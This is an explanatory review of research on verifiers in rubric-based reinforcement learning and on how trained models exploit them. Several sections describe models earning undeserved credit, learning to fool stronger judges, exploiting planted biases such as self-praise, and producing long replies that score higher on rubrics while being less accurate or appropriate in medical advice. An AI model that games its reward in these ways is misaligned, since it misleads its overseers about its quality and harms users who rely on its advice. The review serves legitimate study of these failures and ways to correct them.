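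The panel's verdicts are not ground truth either. Against pass-or-fail labels from medical experts, its unanimous verdicts scored 80.5 on a measure of agreement that counts passes and fails equally, compared with 80.2 for the strong verifier and 76.3 for the weak one. When the panel rejects a credit from the strong verifier, the panel is therefore far from certain to be right, and the 15% to 21% may include many of its own mistakes. Gupta and Joshi also describe a study in which models trained against reasoning judges learned to produce outputs that fooled the stronger reference judge as well.

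The reward from the weak verifier kept rising to the end of training, so it could not show when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues found a stopping signal that doesn't require the panel, which they call the self-internalization gap. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, let it write responses, and then measured how much less likely the same model was to write them without the rubric. Across the four runs, the movement of this gap correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97. Even before training, the model earned 0.75 from the panel in medicine when given the rubric as instructions, whereas the model trained with the weak verifier never got above 0.38 without the rubric in its prompt.

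### Three kinds of verifier error

The team collected 53,447 credits that the panel had rejected, and GPT-5.4 wrote one sentence on the cause of each. The team then sorted these sentences into three kinds. The examples in the table use an invented criterion, "asks how old the baby is and explains why age matters".

| Kind of error | Share | What the verifier does | Example of a response it credits |
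|---|---|---|---|
| Partial compound | 36.0% | Accepts part of a criterion that has several parts | Asks the baby's age and gives no reason |
| Implicit as explicit | 34.6% | Infers something that the response never states | Notes that advice depends on the child |
| Imprecise verification | 29.4% | Accepts a related idea or the right general topic | Asks for the baby's temperature |

The weak verifier made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, with nearly the same proportions of each type. The classification probably makes the panel look more accurate than it was. GPT-5.4, which was a member of the panel, was told to explain why the verifier was fooled, so it would also have recorded a verifier error where the panel had wrongly rejected a credit.

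Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested for undeserved credit more directly. They took 1,000 training responses that had earned credit and had GPT-5.5 delete whatever met the criterion, leaving only general statements. GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0% of the criteria, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini still credited 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted general statements and kept the required content, the two verifiers credited 93.1% and 95.0%. GPT-5.5 may have left some of the required content in the first set of edits, but it would have had to do so very often to explain the 82.0% and 69.8%. In the earlier edit test of medical answers, it was not certain that every response had earned the credit before the edit.

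The proposed remedy is to score each criterion on whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports it, then use the lowest of the three scores. Models trained with the full method scored 6.0 to 20.4 points higher on PubMedQA, a medical question-answering test, than models trained with a fixed verifier and rubric. The method also revises criteria, changes weights and adds a second reward, so the gain can't be attributed to the lowest-score rule alone.

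A verifier can also reward features that no criterion mentions. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted such preferences by adding 0.5 to the reward whenever a response showed a chosen feature, such as favored words or self-praise. They logged the ordinary rubric score separately. In six of eight runs with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the total kept climbing while the ordinary score levelled off or fell. On instruction-following prompts, the model began to exploit favored words at about step 116 but self-praise only at about step 478. Early in that training, favored words had tended to appear in good responses and self-praise in bad ones. On medical prompts, the model rewarded for self-praise finished at 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without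 the bonus.

Logging two curves exposed this hacking because the researchers had made the bias a separate component. An ordinary verifier's biases are mixed into its yes-or-no verdicts, so logging those verdicts cannot isolate the biases.

### Qualities that no criterion measures

Even a perfect verifier could check only what the rubric lists. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with the strong verifier against the untrained model on 500 prompts. The panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when judging without it.

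Without the rubric, the judges rated each response from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Completeness is the only quality that improved, and it is what the rubrics mostly reward. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting style. Only 8.6% went to criteria that check for errors or forbid something. The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and the number of incorrect claims also rose.

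Logging scores by type of criterion would have provided only a weak warning. After training, the model met more of the criteria that require something (42.5%, up from 27.6%) and slightly fewer of the others (49.6%, down from 51.6%). It also met more of the criteria on factual correctness (39.1%, up from 36.2%), which would have been reassuring even though the judges without a rubric rated its facts as worse.

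The size of the reversal depends partly on the judges' instructions. The prompt for judging without a rubric included instructions to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate response. That rule is sensible for medical advice, but it counts against the kind of response that the training produced. Each configuration also had only one training run. Still, each of the three judges favored the untrained model, on 68% to 73% of prompts.

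HealthBench's rubrics put 22.5% of their weight on errors and things to avoid. On HealthBench, judging with the rubric and judging without it agreed on 58.5% of the prompts where neither ended in a tie, compared with 27.8% for the rubrics from the training collection. This is consistent with the missing criteria causing the gap, but the prompts also differ.

A better verifier reduced the decline even in qualities that the rubric left out. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak verifier and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

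### Easy criteria that make up for hard ones

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* finds the same reversal and traces it mainly to the weighted sum. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on medical prompts and measured its coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on criteria written for each case, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on and that training never used, such as whether an emergency referral is clear and easy to find.

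Over three seeds, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model's 10,890-character reply met neither of the two physician criteria for that case.

The paper gives an explanation similar to Verma's for the search agent, that a weighted sum lets a model make up for a low score on a hard component with high scores on easy ones. Here, a reminder to drink fluids can add as much to the reward as the right decision about urgency, and the reminder is almost trivial to produce.

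The proposed remedy is the grouped reward from the edit test, with two to five groups for each prompt:

R = Σ_j W_j (Π_{k in j} s_k) / Σ_j W_j

W_j is the combined weight of the criteria in group j. Each criterion gates the rest of its group, much as essential criteria gate the whole reward in Yu and colleagues' method.

When a group's weight is awarded only if every criterion is met, the reward for learning one criterion depends on how often the model meets the others. Suppose a group has five equally weighted criteria and the model meets each of the other four 30% of the time, independently. Learning to meet the fifth then adds an average of 0.3⁴, or 0.8%, of the group's weight. If the model meets the other four 90% of the time, it adds 66%. Under a weighted sum, it would add 20% in both cases.

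The full method also rewrites the groups and adds failure conditions. For a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, it turns 32 criteria into four groups, covering the emergency, the possible causes, the expected tests and clear communication. The emergency group fails if the response presents the situation as non-urgent.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
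| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Groups with the original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Rewritten groups with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| All criteria rewritten as one group | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| One overall score for the original rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Rewritten groups recovered 10.8 points of appropriateness and also raised coverage, but appropriateness remained 17.3 points below its level before training. The reward still sums the groups' scores, so a longer response can still score higher. After training, the model's responses averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000.

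In the table, partial credit within a group and a single overall score both did as well as a strict all-or-nothing rule. None of these rewards gives credit for a single criterion by itself. Putting all the criteria into one group left about two thirds of the rollout groups with identical rewards, so those groups contributed nothing to training.

### Controls for length, judge and drift

Response length is an obvious possible cause of the low appropriateness score. Halving the response limit made responses 42% shorter but barely changed appropriateness, which was 27.1. The control is incomplete, because those responses still averaged 6,800 characters, more than twice the untrained model's length. However, the rewritten groups scored higher with even longer responses, so length can't be the whole cause.

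They next added a KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting from its original output probabilities. Mild penalties left the weighted sum at 25.8 and 27.9. The strongest raised it to 49.3, but coverage was only 28.4 and responses were almost as short as before training. The paper concludes that the penalty restores appropriateness only by stopping the model from learning. Results were more encouraging for the rewritten groups, which reached 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage with a medium penalty. This kept close to half of the coverage gain but lost six points of appropriateness.

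Changing the judge that scored appropriateness changed the size of the fall but not its direction:

| Judge | Untrained model | Weighted sum | Rewritten groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-lite | 78.0 | 69.8 | 75.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.1 | 26.0 | 36.8 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 33.7 | 14.4 | 20.3 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which produced the headline figures, agreed with physicians' labels almost as well as physicians agreed with each other (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement).

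This control covers only the evaluation. During training, every rubric reward came from one verifier, Doubao-mini. Doubao-lite, a related model, accepted responses that DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected on 27.5% of the physician criteria before training and on about 45% after training with the weighted sum. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a growing share of undeserved credit with their weak verifier, so verifier error may have contributed to the fall here too.

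In medicine, imitation learning made better use of this data than reinforcement learning. A model trained to imitate good responses from the same rubric collection reached 66.3 for appropriateness, and its HealthBench score was level with that of the model trained with the rewritten groups. However, it lost 5.1 points on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, while the models trained with the weighted sum and the rewritten groups both gained.

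On a broader appropriateness measure that applies to any field, the weighted sum lowered scores by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in writing.

### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) changes which criteria count at each step but leaves the verifier and the criteria themselves unchanged. Before computing the reward, it removes a random share of the prompt's criteria, always keeping at least three, and applies the weighted sum to the rest. All rollouts in a group get the same selection, so that none scores higher simply because it was scored on easier criteria. The verifier still grades the full rubric in a single call, so the method needs no extra grading and the log can still contain every verdict.

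Randomly dropping criteria is meant to make a trick aimed at one criterion earn reward less reliably. If a response leads its group because of a single criterion, dropping half of the criteria removes the lead on half of the steps. If ten criteria each supply a tenth of the lead, between 30% and 70% of it survives about nine times in ten. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition and do not claim to have shown that it is the mechanism.

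They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded responses to held-out prompts. The overclaim fraction is the share of criteria that the verifier credits and the stronger judge rejects. It counts every criterion at a checkpoint, whereas the exploitation rate counts only new credits.

Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's medical score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the verifier's score rose to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. The next table shows the stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600.

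| Model size | Medicine: no dropout / 30% / 50% | Science: no dropout / 30% / 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 / 29.2 / 30.1 | 50.4 / 56.8 / 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 / 23.9 / 26.2 | 41.6 / 47.0 / 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 / 18.0 / 16.3 | 34.4 / 36.8 / 37.8 |

For the largest model, dropping half the criteria reduced overclaiming from 40.4% to 37.2% in medicine and from 37.3% to 29.5% in science. More than a third of the medical criteria still received credit that the stronger judge rejected.

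The science gains are more convincing than the medical ones, since both dropout rates helped at every size. The medical gains are within the variation between runs. At 4 billion parameters, the team ran 50% dropout in medicine twice and got 26.2 and 23.1, the second of which is no better than training without dropout.

Dropout mainly slowed the decline after the peak. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter science run reached 67.5% at its best checkpoint, well above the 57.4% that the run with dropout averaged later on. The method is therefore most useful to a team that can't afford to run a stronger judge to find the peak.

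Two variations show that the choice of criteria matters. Many rubrics state one requirement several times in different words. If three criteria repeat a requirement and the program drops each independently with 50% probability, it drops all three only 12.5% of the time. Dropping similar criteria together removes the requirement 50% of the time. This raised the stronger judge's score by 0.8 to 2.8 points over ordinary dropout in six comparisons. The largest gain, in medicine at 4 billion parameters, is measured against the weaker of the two ordinary-dropout runs, and it would be a loss against the stronger one.

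The other variation did the opposite of dropout, giving more weight to the criteria on which a group's rollouts differed most. The model trained this way scored 27.0 in medicine, below the 28.2 from ordinary training, and overclaimed more. Criteria with a large share of the variance influence the update most, but they may also be the ones the model is learning to game.

### The verifier, the criteria and the sum

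Mahmoud and colleagues varied the verifier and held the weighted sum fixed. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* varied how the criteria combine and held the verifier fixed. Yang and colleagues held both the verifier and the weighted sum fixed and varied which criteria counted at each step. The three causes can't be ranked by comparing these experiments, because the experiments used different models and measures of quality.

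One set of runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* does allow a direct comparison between the list of criteria and the way they combine. The researchers added one fixed criterion to every rubric, asking the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking:

| Appropriateness | Original criteria | One criterion added |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| Rewritten groups | 36.8 | 43.1 |

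The extra criterion recovered 8.2 points and the grouping 10.8. Together they recovered 17.1, nearly the sum, so both explanations of the reversal seem partly right. The extra criterion has some advantage in this comparison because it describes almost exactly what the physician criteria measure. Even with both changes, the model scored 11 points lower than before training.

Verifier error also changes how the criteria combine. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu et al., 2026) defines a criterion's reward gain as its average score on responses that meet it minus its average score on responses that don't. The criterion's effective weight is its assigned weight multiplied by this gain. If a verifier credits 90% of the responses that meet a criterion and 70% of those that don't, the criterion has a fifth of its intended weight. If the verifier credits both groups equally often,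 the criterion has no effective weight, although its firing rate may look normal.

Equalising the gains is not a reliable fix. When Fan and colleagues used the true labels to equalise the gains of scores that express the verifier's confidence, the share of response sets ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. This is partly because dividing by a small gain amplifies the noise in that criterion. GDPO runs the same risk when it normalises a component that barely varies.

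How much the method of combining criterion scores matters may depend on whether a model is training against the combined score. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) compared different weights and hierarchies for rubrics used only to evaluate responses, and found no consistent improvement once the criterion verdicts were fixed. The responses weren't optimised against those rubrics, so they were less likely to meet easy criteria in place of hard ones.

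The remedies can also work against each other. Splitting a compound criterion into its parts removes the verifier's most common error, but it creates more small items that a model can earn credit for separately. Grouping criteria has the reverse effect. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the verifier returns one verdict for a whole group, so it must check a long compound requirement, and the log no longer shows which part failed. An engineer could keep the separate verdicts and multiply them in code, but the errors would then accumulate. With eight criteria in a group and a verifier that wrongly refuses 5% of deserved credits, a perfect response would earn the group's weight only about 66% of the time.
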